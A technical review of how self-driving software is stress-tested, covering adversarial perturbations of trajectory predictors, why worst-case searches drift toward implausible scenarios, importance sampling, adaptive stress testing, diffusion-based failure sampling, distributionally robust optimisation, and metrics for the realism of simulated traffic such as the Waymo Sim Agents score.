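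Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s, and the search adds 1 m/s² of acceleration for the 1.1 seconds between the first and last snapshots of the past. At the time of the forecast, the car is 0.6 m ahead of its recorded position and moving 1.1 m/s faster. If it keeps that speed and the predictor forecasts this perfectly, the average displacement error over the next 1.2 seconds is

0.6 + 1.1 × 0.65 ≈ 1.3 m,

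where 0.65 seconds is the average time from the forecast to the predicted positions. This is more than the 1.030 m that the Delft group measured when it perturbed the controls. So that figure could, in principle, contain no failure of the predictor at all.

The two versions of AdvDO suggest that the effect is large in practice. Across the four predictors Cao and colleagues tested (the two in the table, each with and without a map), the error rose by 1.3 to 1.6 m when the car's state at the time of the forecast could change, but by only 0.3 to 0.6 m when that state stayed as recorded. Over a six-second forecast, a car travelling just 0.5 m/s faster than in the recording is on average 1.6 m ahead of its recorded position. Much of the error increase under AdvDO may therefore come from accurate forecasts of a car that really is moving differently.

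The Delft group dealt with this problem by constraining the future path, since comparing the forecast with the recording makes more sense if the altered car can still roughly follow its recorded path. But the car can still change speed, and the displacement error compares positions at the same moment. A car that accelerated steadily until it was 0.15 m ahead of its recorded position would be moving about 0.27 m/s faster than recorded, and a perfect forecast of it at that speed would have an average error of 0.33 m. Even the 0.250 m error in the last row may therefore include little real forecasting failure.

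### Attacks aimed at collisions

Physical limits made much less difference when the search aimed at collisions. One attack tried to make Trajectron++ predict a crash where none would happen. On unaltered input, 1.5% of the model's forecasts hit the oncoming car. This rose slightly, to 2.0% when the search perturbed positions, 2.1% when it perturbed controls to keep the motion feasible, and 2.0% when it also constrained the future path.

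The Delft group also designed an attack that hides a collision. The search changed the turning car's future so that it hit the oncoming car, and changed its past so that the forecast stayed close to the original, harmless one. About 74% of the altered paths led to a collision when the search perturbed positions, and 72% when it perturbed controls. The group considers a hidden collision more dangerous than a false alarm, because the self-driving car might not notice the threat until 1.2 seconds or less before impact.

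A weakness therefore remained under realistic tests, but it's less clear that this one is a flaw in the predictor. In the version that perturbed controls, the largest change to the past was typically only 7 cm. If two nearly identical pasts can lead to a safe turn and a crash, no predictor can tell which will follow. The 72% is how often the altered car hit the ego vehicle's recorded trajectory, regardless of what the predictor forecast.

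A good predictor would assign the crash some probability, and a good planner would allow for it. In this attack, 1.8% of the forecasts included a collision. The experiment did not measure how often real drivers turn into an oncoming car from such a position, so we cannot tell whether 1.8% is too low.

Cao and colleagues also gave the erroneous forecasts to two planners that replanned every half second. One planner collided in 12 of 150 scenes, and the other collided in 7 and left the road in 23. However, the surrounding cars were replaying their logs, and one of the collisions illustrated in the paper is a rear-end crash after the ego vehicle stopped. Some of these collisions may therefore be replay artefacts like those described earlier.

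### Other predictors and other roads

The left-turn experiment covered one predictor and one manoeuvre in a simulator. The recorded positions were noisy, and the Delft group smoothed them before the attacks. L-GAP also contains several crashes, with accelerations and steering well outside normal driving. These loosened any limits taken from the data, which helps explain why the statistical limits barely reduced the accelerations.

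The sampling rate matters too. In this experiment, L-GAP has ten snapshots a second, while the datasets Zhang and colleagues used have two or five. At two snapshots a second, the same displacements would imply accelerations 25 times smaller, or about 2 m/s² instead of 53. The trajectories in their original experiments were probably much less extreme than the ones their method produced here. When Cao and colleagues ran that method at two snapshots a second, only 9 to 14% of the trajectories exceeded the curvature limit.

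All the perturbations in these experiments came from a search for large errors, so the results don't show how predictors respond to random noise of the same size.

The same group has since tried feasible attacks on more predictors. In the journal version of the left-turn work, Schumann and colleagues report significant increases in prediction errors and collision rates for two predictors on several datasets. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025), in *STEP*, attacked three predictors on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, attacked two predictors on rounD and L-GAP. The attacks in the 2025 *STEP* paper and the 2026 paper perturbed the controls and constrained the future trajectory.

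The table gives displacement errors in metres for different limits on how far the attack could move the car. *STEP* counts only the best of six forecasts, so its figures are not directly comparable with the others.

| Test | Predictor | Data | Unaltered | 0.25 m limit | 1 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STEP* | ADAPT | rounD | 1.735 | 1.821 | 2.319 |
| *STEP* | AutoBot | rounD | 1.646 | 14.477 | 14.494 |
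| *STEP* | Wayformer | rounD | 1.359 | 10.178 | 10.228 |
| Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues | Trajectron++ | L-GAP | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues | Trajectron++ | rounD | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues | ADAPT | L-GAP | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues | ADAPT | rounD | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |

These results don't show that predictors are generally safe from feasible attacks. On L-GAP, the error of Trajectron++ more than quadrupled under the 1 m limit, whereas in the 2025 experiment it roughly doubled under a 0.9 m limit. The errors on unaltered input also differ, so the two set-ups were not identical. On the roundabouts, the error of Trajectron++ rose more than fortyfold under the smallest limit, while ADAPT's rose by about a fifth.

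AutoBot's error is almost the same under every limit. Attacks designed to mislead ADAPT or Wayformer also produced the same error in AutoBot, to within 2 cm, as attacks designed for AutoBot itself. Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker would not need access to the exact predictor in a car. But if neither the size of the change nor its target matters, the search for a misleading trajectory may not be causing the error. The attack procedure also smooths the trajectories to keep acceleration and curvature reasonable, and AutoBot may fail on any trajectory smoothed this way. Running the recorded trajectories through the same procedure without an attack would help to settle the question.

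The Trajectron++ result on roundabouts is better evidence of a real weakness. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues retrained the predictor with random noise added to the controls, then averaged its forecasts over 20 noisy copies of each input. Under the 0.25 m limit, this reduced the error from 4.989 m to 0.487 m. Since a predictor can get within half a metre of the recorded future even after the past is altered this much, an unsuitable reference can't explain most of the original error. On unaltered input, the retraining and averaging raised the error from 0.116 m to 0.376 m.

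Neither set of tests compared the feasible attack with an attack on positions, so they don't show how much larger the errors on roundabouts would have been if the motion had been physically impossible.

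## What a worst case means when scenarios can be implausible

In the left-turn experiment, the search that could move recorded positions freely ended with average accelerations above 50 m/s². It reached impossible motion because it was maximising the forecast error, and the errors were largest there. A closed-loop search for crashes can produce impossible motion for the same reason.

### Why the maximum tends to be implausible

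Let S be the set of scenarios that a search may return, and let L(Y) be a loss that rises as the planner comes closer to a crash. A worst-case search looks for

max over Y in S of L(Y).

Some scenarios in S are plausible, meaning that real traffic produces similar ones, even if only rarely. The rest are implausible. The maximum loss over S is therefore either the highest loss among the plausible scenarios, which the tester wants to know, or the highest loss among the implausible ones, whichever is larger.

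The second number is usually larger. An eight-second trajectory has 160 coordinates, and most ways of changing them lead away from real driving, so nearly all of S is surplus unless S is very tight. Crashes are also easy to produce in the surplus. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing* that a car approaching head-on can swerve into the ego vehicle's lane at the last moment, and no planner can prevent that collision. In plausible traffic, by contrast, engineers have already fixed most of the failures they could find.

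A stronger search is more likely to return an implausible crash as the worst case. Suppose that one in every 1,000 scenarios in S is an implausible crash, and that plausible crashes are far rarer. If a tester draws 100 scenarios at random, the chance of including an implausible crash is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%, so the worst scenario found will probably be a plausible near miss. With 10,000 draws, the chance rises to 99.995%. An optimiser that follows the slope of the loss finds an implausible crash in far fewer steps. Extra computing power can therefore make the result less informative, unless the tester also shrinks S.

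Passing an extreme test also gives little assurance that a system is safe. Engineers who test hardware often assume that a system that survives the hardest case will survive all the easier ones. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) argues that this assumption generally fails for self-driving software, because the software doesn't always choose the best available action. For example, a planner might stop correctly for a very small gap in traffic, then misjudge a slightly larger one and pull out. The paper calls such cases anomalies.

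### Three questions and two planners

A tester may want to know whether a system can fail at all, how often it will fail, or which of two systems is safer. Only the first question can be answered without probabilities. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) calls the search for any failure *falsification*, and distinguishes it from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure.

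For a self-driving car, the answer to the first question is almost always yes, and the tester knows this before running any tests. Falsification is still useful for debugging, since engineers can study the crash it finds. But it provides very little information about safety, as an example with two hypothetical planners shows.

Planner A crashes if the car ahead brakes at full force just after cutting in, which happens in 1 in 10,000 scenarios. Planner B avoids that crash, but crashes if three nearby cars swerve towards it within the same tenth of a second, which happens in 1 in 10¹² scenarios.

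| | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the event that causes a crash | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10¹² |
| Result of an unconstrained search | crash found | crash found |
| Expected crashes in a billion scenarios | 100,000 | 0.001 |

An unconstrained search gives both planners the same score, although A crashes a hundred million times as often as B. If the score also counts impact speed, B may even score worse than A.

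### Weighting failures by their probability

The second question asks for the probability of failure,

P_fail = ∫ F(Y) p(Y | X, M) dY,

where F(Y) is 1 if the planner crashes in scenario Y and 0 if it doesn't. A scenario to which p gives no probability adds nothing to the integral, however violent the crash. The formula takes p as given, and whether recorded traffic supplies the right p is a separate dispute.

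The simplest way to estimate the integral is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing N scenarios from p and counting the crashes. When crashes are rare, the relative error is about 1/√(N · P_fail). Measuring the crash rate to within 10% therefore takes about 10⁶ simulations for planner A and 10¹⁴ for planner B.

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, spent three weeks on a computer cluster running Monte Carlo simulations of a car (the ego vehicle) crossing an intersection with one other car present. When the other car came from the same road as the ego vehicle, 707 million simulations produced 1,028 crashes, or 1.45 per million. The simulator was simple, and a detailed one would take much longer.

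Importance sampling needs fewer simulations. The tester draws scenarios from a different distribution q, in which dangerous events are more common, and corrects for this by giving each scenario the weight w = p/q. The estimate is

P_fail ≈ (1/N) · Σ F(Yᵢ) · w(Yᵢ).

Suppose q makes each planner's fatal event happen in 1 scenario out of 10. In 1,000 draws, each planner crashes about 100 times. For planner A, each crash has a weight of 10⁻⁴/0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is 100 × 0.001/1,000 = 10⁻⁴, which is correct. For planner B, each crash has a weight of 10⁻¹¹, so the estimate is 10⁻¹². The weights recover the difference in probability even though the crash counts are about the same. An ordinary optimiser's results can't be corrected this way, because it doesn't draw its scenarios from a known q.

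The weights also show how much information the sample contains. A standard measure is the effective sample size,

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose that 990 of 1,000 scenarios have zero weight because p rules them out, and the other ten have the same weight w. The effective sample size is then (10w)²/(10w²) = 10, so the tester has run 1,000 simulations and learned about as much as from ten ordinary draws. Unequal weights lower the effective sample size further. If nine of the ten scenarios have a weight of 1 and the last has a weight of 100, it is 1.2.

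A large effective sample size doesn't guarantee a good estimate. If q never produces some type of failure, the weights show no sign of the omission, and the estimate is too low.

Long scenarios are hard for importance sampling even when q is close to p. Suppose that 96 independent Gaussian numbers describe a scenario, as in one of the intersection tests discussed below, and that q gives each number a standard deviation 20% larger than p does. The expected squared weight is then 1.05⁹⁶, or about 110, so 1,000 samples have an effective size of about nine. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods that includes practitioners' views, reports that companies already use related sampling techniques and regard high-dimensional scenario spaces as the main limitation.

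*Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) shows the effect of a badly chosen q. The ego vehicle turned left onto a two-lane road while other drivers occasionally braked, accelerated, or switched their turn signals. Sampling all these disturbances equally often produced many more crashes than Monte Carlo sampling, but the crashes were extremely unlikely because they depended on so many rare disturbances. The paper's method, which works backwards from crashes, found more failures and more likely ones. In one, the ego vehicle pulled out in front of a car that had its turn signal on but went straight, as happens when real drivers forget to cancel their signals.

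The best possible q is p restricted to the scenarios that end in failure. Every sample then has the same weight, P_fail, so using this q exactly would require already knowing the answer. Practical methods approach this q in stages. The cross-entropy method repeatedly fits a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Subset simulation splits a rare event into more common steps, such as a gap below 10 m, then a gap below 5 m given that it is below 10 m. Six steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, give an event with a probability of 1 in a million. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) lets q change with the state of the simulation, so that it can disturb the traffic when a disturbance matters.

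### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Lee and colleagues developed it to test aircraft collision avoidance software. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) then applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing.

The method treats the search as a game in which a reinforcement-learning agent (a program that learns by trial and error to collect reward) plays against the planner:

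1. At each time step, the agent chooses a disturbance x_t. In the crossing test, this was the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors.
2. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the planner respond, and moves on to the next state.
3. The agent receives the reward log p(x_t | s_t), where p is a model of how likely the disturbance is in the current state s_t. Unlikely disturbances therefore cost more.
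4. If the run ends in a crash, the agent receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it pays a penalty that grows with the distance by which the two missed each other.
5. After many runs, the agent learns which disturbances earn the most in total.

The sum of the log probabilities of the steps is the log-likelihood of the whole sequence. If the bonus is large enough, the agent first learns to cause a crash and then looks for more likely ways to cause one. A perfect search of this kind would distinguish the two planners above, returning 10⁻⁴ for A and 10⁻¹² for B.

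Comparing planners by their most likely failure can still mislead, because a planner may have many ways to fail. A planner with a million separate failures, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, crashes in 1 scenario out of 1,000. That is ten times as often as planner A, even though its most likely failure is 100,000 times less likely than A's.

When disturbances are continuous, the likelihood is a density, and a failure with a high density can still be rare. In the earlier example of 96 Gaussian numbers, each with a standard deviation of 1, suppose the planner crashes whenever the first number exceeds 4. In the most likely failure, the first number is just above 4 and all the others are zero. Its density is about e⁴⁰ times that of a typical random draw, yet the planner crashes in only about 3 of every 100,000 draws. The scenario is also unnaturally regular, because the only disturbance in it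 is the one that causes the crash.

Koren and colleagues did find a real weakness. Their car ignored pedestrians who were not yet in the road, so it could react too late to people moving quickly off the kerb. They built the car from a simple driving rule and say it is not a safe design, so the result shows that the search works, but not how well it would work against a good planner.

Unavoidable collisions were an early problem. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) reports 25 failures from running adaptive stress testing on a crossing with two cars and two pedestrians. In every one, the leading car had stopped well short of the crossing and a pedestrian moved too close to it. The planner could not have prevented any of these failures, and they were all essentially the same.

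Rewarding the agent for finding failures unlike its earlier ones made the failures more varied. In four of the 25 new failures, the leading car braked too little for a pedestrian, and in six the second car came too close to the first. The other 15 were still caused by pedestrians. In a separate test, Corso and colleagues counted a crash only if the car had broken the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for long enough beforehand. The search then found cases such as a car that, because of sensor errors, fails to stop for someone walking out in front of it. These results depend on the rules, and the test assumed that the car could react instantly.

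Comparing two systems filters out many unavoidable crashes without any rules about blame. Lee and colleagues run both systems in parallel simulations with the same random seeds, and reward the agent when one fails and the other does not. An unavoidable crash usually happens to both systems, so it brings no reward. They used this method to find where a new aircraft system was weaker than the one it was to replace. Deciding which system is safer overall would also require knowing where the old one is weaker and how likely each case is.

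The hardest fault to fix is the dependence on p. Koren and colleagues assumed that a pedestrian's accelerations are Gaussian with mean zero and independent from one step to the next, and they leave a more realistic model to future work. Applied to cars, an assumption like this can be badly wrong about ordinary driving. Suppose the model gives a car's acceleration a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s² at each step, with ten steps a second. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds is eight standard deviations from the mean at 20 steps in a row. Under the model, this is 10²⁷⁸ times less likely than steady driving, though drivers brake like that every day. The agent will therefore avoid hard braking and choose a long series of small nudges, which may be much rarer on the road.

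### Sampling every kind of failure

More recent methods try to sample from the whole distribution of failures, which is p restricted to crashes, instead of finding only its peak. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting et al., 2024) uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Each sample is a sequence of disturbances.

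The method first trains the model on disturbances drawn from p. In each later round, the model generates new sequences, the simulator measures how close each one comes to a failure, and the model trains again on those that came closest. The threshold for selecting sequences tightens until the model mostly generates failures. Because a diffusion model can represent several separate clusters, it can keep different kinds of failure that an optimiser would reduce to one.

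One weakness is that the published training step does not weight the samples by p/q. After the first round, the samples come from the model itself, so the final mixture of failures is not guaranteed to match their true frequencies. Delecki and colleagues therefore compare the results with failures from brute-force sampling. This took six million simulations for their intersection test with 96 numbers.

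Wang and colleagues extended the method to work from any starting position of the two cars at their intersection. They trained a separate model for each road the other car could come from, because the failures were likely to differ between roads. Training took about 16 hours on one graphics card for the rarest crashes, in which the other car came from the ego vehicle's own road. They evaluated the generated failures by how closely they matched the common failures from the Monte Carlo simulations and how much of the full range of failures they covered. They report realistic and varied failures in many traffic situations. This check needs the Monte Carlo failures, so it would be hard to repeat in a detailed simulator.

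In all these diffusion tests, the disturbances are errors in what the ego vehicle perceives, so the other car's motion can be ordinary. The argument about surplus still applies, but p now describes sensor errors instead of traffic. Wang and colleagues chose a noise level that would give a workable number of crashes, rather than measuring the errors on a real sensor.

*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on the driving software of a commercial self-driving truck. In the test, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position.

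| Method | Simulations | Share ending in a crash | Average log-likelihood of the noise in crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 |

The Monte Carlo result is consistent with a fairly high crash rate. With no crashes in 2,000 runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. Planner A would complete 2,000 runs without a crash 82% of the time.

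Adaptive stress testing found by far the most crashes, but it did badly at finding likely ones, which is its goal. On average, its noise sequences were about 10⁶⁰⁰ times less likely than the diffusion sampler's. The sequences end at the crash, so their lengths may differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Warner and colleagues found that the agent often shifted the vehicle's perceived position to the right before the crash, even though the shift did not help cause the crash. The agent's crashes also tended to follow a single pattern.

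The reward settings affected how improbable the agent's scenarios were. In short training runs, raising the fixed penalty for not crashing from 500 to 10,000 raised the crash rate from 45% to 96%, while the average log-likelihood fell from −2,465 to −5,360. Results for penalties between these two did not follow a smooth trend, and Warner and colleagues were able to search only a limited range of settings. Still, the results at the lowest and highest penalties are consistent with the argument about stronger searches.

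The diffusion sampler's nine crashes are easier to interpret. Warner and colleagues count four as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it cannot do. They attribute the other five to the planner. The 3.1% is the sampler's success rate at causing crashes, not an estimate of how often the truck would crash on the road.

Warner and colleagues did not measure the truck's sensor errors either. They treat their noise model as an upper limit and argue that a truck with better sensors should be at least as safe. This may not hold if real errors persist from one step to the next. At 50 m, the model's lengthwise error has a standard deviation of 2 m, so a 2 m error at any single step is ordinary. But if the errors are independent, as the model assumes, the probability that they average at least 2 m in a given direction over 50 steps is about 1 in 10¹². The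 method would therefore rarely test a persistent 2 m error, even though a misaligned sensor could routinely produce one.

In *How corner is a corner case?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let the tester choose how extreme a scenario should be instead of asking for a crash. They train a model to estimate how dangerous the next seven seconds on a motorway usually become, given the recent motion. They measure danger by the shortest time between one vehicle leaving a piece of road and another arriving there. A tester who chooses the 90th percentile is asking for a scenario more dangerous than 90% of the plausible continuations of the same situation. Because the percentile is relative to the situation, a one-second gap might count as ordinary in dense traffic but extreme on a quiet road.

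The generated scenarios came within 5 percentage points of the requested percentile in 1,422 of 1,440 cases. That is precise enough to build a library of mild and moderately dangerous tests, but not to separate the two invented planners, whose fatal events both lie above the 99.99th percentile. Each recorded situation has only one recorded future, so the model has to infer the rest of the distribution from other situations, and it has the least evidence at the far end. The percentile also measures only danger, so a scenario with an ordinary gap between vehicles can still contain strange driving.

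### Worst-case distributions

A worst case can also be a whole distribution of scenarios. In distributionally robust optimisation, the evaluator considers every distribution Q that is close to p and reports the highest average loss among them:

max over Q with D(Q, p) ≤ ρ of E_Q[L(Y)].

Here D measures the distance between the two distributions, ρ is the largest distance allowed, and E_Q is the average over scenarios drawn from Q. The set of allowed distributions, often called a ball, reflects the assumption that future traffic will differ somewhat from past traffic. Cheng, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Generative Models for Decision-Making under Distributional Shift*, say that planning for this calls for "adverse but plausible" distributions. Whether the worst Q is plausible depends mostly on D.

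One common choice is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(Q‖p) = E_Q[log(Q/p)].

The Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from p is infinite if Q gives any probability to scenarios that p rules out, so no distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around p can include motion that is impossible under p. The worst Q in the ball is p reweighted by an exponential function of the loss, which makes crashes that are already possible under p more frequent without adding new kinds.

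The ball is much less good at keeping very rare events rare. To raise an event from probability p to probability q, Q needs a divergence of

q · ln(q/p) + (1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With ρ = 0.6, planner A's crash rate can rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 10%, and planner B's can rise from 1 in 10¹² to about 2.6%. The ratio between them falls from a hundred million to about four. Even with ρ = 0.01, it is only about seven. The shift needed to raise a crash to a given probability depends on the logarithm of p, so a crash that is a hundred million times rarer needs only a few times as much shift. Such a robust score excludes impossible events, but it still rates a planner that fails once in a trillion scenarios as fairly dangerous.

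In practice, the evaluator can only reweight a finite set of samples. If none of 1,000 sampled scenarios contains a crash, no reweighting will produce one.

The Wasserstein distance allows new scenarios. It measures the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability from place to place, so it stays finite even if Q contains scenarios that p doesn't. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, use a version in which the evaluator replaces each sample x with the v that maximises

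L(v) − ‖v − x‖² / (2γ).

The first term rewards a higher loss, the second penalizes the squared distance moved, and a larger γ weakens the penalty. Applied to logs, this penalized search for a perturbation has to be repeated for every recording. Cheng and colleagues also train a neural network to make these moves, so that it can generate worst cases from new samples without another search. They tested it on simulated data and small images, not on traffic.

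If the evaluator measures distance on positions, jerky trajectories again count as small changes. In an eight-second trajectory with ten positions a second, shifting the positions alternately 10 cm ahead and 10 cm behind gives a squared distance of 80 × 0.01 = 0.8 m², but implies impossible accelerations of 40 m/s². The smooth drift described earlier, between 1 m ahead and 1 m behind, is easy to drive but has a squared distance of about 40 m², 50 times as large.

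The limit on distance also applies only to the average over samples. If the average squared distance may be 0.04 m², an evaluator can leave 999 of 1,000 scenarios unchanged and move the last one by a squared distance of 40 m². A small ball can therefore contain a few scenarios that are very far from anything in the logs.

One remedy is to measure distance between latent variables instead of raw data. In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, Ren and Majumdar (2021) train robots to grasp objects. They note that changes to raw data such as pixels are usually unrealistic, so they define the Wasserstein ball on the latent variables of a model trained on real objects. A small change in these variables alters something like the width of a mug's opening.

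Zhang, Li and Jin (2026), in *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead require every candidate Q to come from a generative model, and they use a smoothed version of the Wasserstein distance to limit how far its samples may be from the original ones. They tested this on 200 tasks in which a simulated robot had to cross a space among pedestrians. The robot planned its path against forecasts from a learned model of pedestrian motion, and they then compared the path with what the pedestrians had done.

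| Forecasts the robot planned against | Collisions | Near misses | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 22 | 106 | 200 |
| Worst case, Kullback-Leibler | 14 | 90 | 200 |
| Worst case, generative model | 11 | 55 | 195 |
| Worst case, Wasserstein on positions | 34 | 72 | 142 |

Planning against the Wasserstein worst case led to more collisions than planning without a worst case, and the robot failed to reach its goal in 58 tasks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to forecasts that no longer resembled the way pedestrians move. The robot took distorted routes to avoid places where the forecasts wrongly put pedestrians, and it sometimes collided with pedestrians who were elsewhere.

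The difference between 14 and 11 collisions is too small to rank the other two methods, but the drop in near misses from 90 to 55 is harder to attribute to chance. The 200 tasks came from only 50 recorded scenes, and the pedestrians did not react to the robot. Restricting Q to a generative model also makes the plausibility of the worst case depend on that model. The worst case may include pedestrians who walk through each other if the model can produce them, and it will never include a runner if the model has not learned that people sometimes run.

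## How realism is measured, and what the scores miss

Testers need a way to measure plausibility so they can discard implausible worst cases. Some measures apply to a single trajectory, and others to a large set of simulated scenes or the traffic model that produced them. A model with a good average score can still generate a few scenarios that make no sense.

### Counting violations

A feasibility check works out the controls that would have produced a vehicle's positions and headings. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates acceleration and steering curvature this way from consecutive snapshots, and reports how often each exceeds a fixed limit. The one-second lane change described at the start would fail a check like this, but the car that copies every lane change the ego vehicle makes would pass.

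The off-road rate in *ReactSim-Bench* is the share of snapshots in which a vehicle is outside the drivable area. Collision rates are harder to compare between papers. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) defines a scene collision rate that leaves out the ego vehicle. *ReactSim-Bench* counts collisions with the ego vehicle, but only if the other road user was at fault, based on position and heading at first contact.

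A low collision rate isn't necessarily realistic. Montali and colleagues point out that a simulator in which nobody moves has no collisions. *Long-term Traffic Simulation via Structured Autoregressive Modeling* (Xiao, Feng and Yan, 2026) describes a milder version of this problem in 31-second simulations, where some traffic models never add new vehicles, so the road gradually empties and the remaining cars have less to hit.

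Recorded driving also has nonzero collision and off-road rates. In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse checked 5,000 random scenarios from the Waymo data and found a collision in 4.2% of trajectories and a road departure in 16.3%. Because the data cover ordinary driving, Cornelisse considers the collisions almost certain to be labelling errors. A simulator that matches these rates is therefore copying mistakes in the data, but one that never produces a collision omits events that happen on real roads.

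### Comparing histograms

Another approach compares whole distributions. The tester collects, say, every acceleration in the logs and every acceleration in the simulation, sorts both into the same bins, and measures how far apart the two histograms are. A common choice is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where M = ½(P + Q).

P and Q are the two histograms, M is their average, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the previous section. With base-2 logarithms, the result is 0 for identical histograms and 1 for histograms that have no occupied bins in common.

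Suppose 90% of recorded accelerations are below 2 m/s² and 10% are above, while the simulated ones split evenly. Then P = (0.9, 0.1), Q = (0.5, 0.5) and M = (0.7, 0.3), so

KL(P‖M) = 0.9 · log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1/0.3) ≈ 0.168

KL(Q‖M) = 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.126

and the divergence is their average, 0.147. Some papers report the square root, here 0.38, and call it the Jensen-Shannon distance.

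Rare events hardly affect this number. If emergency braking makes up 1 in 1,000 recorded snapshots and the simulated drivers never brake hard, the divergence is only 0.0005. For a safety test, that omission could matter far more than the difference in the first example. Binning also obscures how extreme a value is. If the last bin holds everything above 10 m/s², 11 and 60 m/s² count the same.

A bigger problem is that a histogram of speeds or accelerations doesn't show which car did what when. Two cars might be travelling at 10 m/s with a 12 m gap between them. If a tester replays the leader's recording one second late and the follower's half a second early, the leader will be 10 m further back and the follower 5 m further forward, so the cars will overlap by 3 m. If the tester shifts every car's recording in a dataset by a different random amount of time, cars will drive through each other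 at junctions and run red lights.

Yet every car follows its recorded path with its recorded speeds and accelerations. Shifting a car's timing by one second replaces only 10 of the 80 snapshots in an eight-second window with others from just before or after, and the differences largely cancel out over thousands of cars. The histograms of speed, acceleration and distance to the road edge therefore stay almost the same.

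A collision rate or a histogram of gaps would reveal the overlaps, but both can miss subtler timing errors. Suppose the follower is 30 m behind the leader and brakes one second after it. If the tester replays the follower's recording 1.5 seconds early, the gap shrinks to an ordinary 15 m and the cars don't collide, but the follower now starts braking half a second before the car it is supposed to be reacting to.

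Scores also depend on which recordings the simulation is compared with. Xiao, Feng and Yan object to comparing a simulated scene with a whole dataset, because fast traffic then scores badly if most of the recordings are of slow traffic. They generated 63 variants of traffic from two models and scored them against the whole dataset and by the Waymo competition's method, which compares each scene with its own recording. The two sets of motion scores were negatively correlated.

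Their alternative cuts the simulated traffic into short segments, uses a trained model to find the most similar recorded segments, and compares the simulated segments only with those. This raised the correlation with the overall Waymo score from 0.74 to 0.83. The method is useful for long simulations, where vehicles come and go and no longer match the ones in the log. But the higher correlation only shows closer agreement with the Waymo score, which has faults of its own.

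### Distance to the nearest recording

A tester can also ask how far a trajectory is from anything in the logs:

d(Y) = min over logged Y′ of (1/T) · Σ ‖y_t − y′_t‖,

where y_t and y′_t are the positions at step t, after lining up the starting points, and T is the number of steps. This rates single trajectories, so it can flag one strange scenario in a large set. But, as with perturbations, a small distance in metres doesn't rule out impossible jitter, and a real manoeuvre that nobody happened to record can be far from every log. And if the tester measures one car at a time, every car in the time-shift example has a distance of practically zero.

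Some researchers instead measure the distance between a neural network's outputs for recorded and simulated traffic. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) feeds 33,398 recorded motorway trajectories and their simulated counterparts to part of a trajectory predictor, which turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, and then compares the two collections of lists. Its simulated traffic was closer to the recordings than IDM traffic was by all three distances it reports. These distances compare collections rather than individual trajectories, and they depend on which details the network keeps. A network trained to forecast may discard details that don't help with forecasting.

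### The Waymo score

Most papers on learned traffic report the score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge. Because each situation has only one recorded future, the challenge measures how probable that future is according to the simulator. Waymo's *Sim Agents* page describes the current version, from 2025:

1. The traffic model simulates each recorded situation 32 times, for eight seconds, and controls every road user including the ego vehicle.
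2. Waymo's software measures ten quantities. Four describe motion (speed, acceleration and their angular equivalents), three describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision), and three describe use of the map (leaving the road, distance to the road edge and running a red light).
3. For each road user and quantity, the software builds a histogram of the values in the 32 simulations.
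4. It looks up the probability of each logged value in that histogram and averages over time.
5. It combines the results in a weighted sum.

The average in step 4 is a geometric mean, exp[(1/T) · Σ log q(h_t)], where h_t is the logged value at time step t and q(h_t) is that value's probability in the histogram. Collisions have one yes-or-no value per simulation. If a car collides in 8 of the 32 simulations but not in the log, its collision score is about 24/32, or 0.75.

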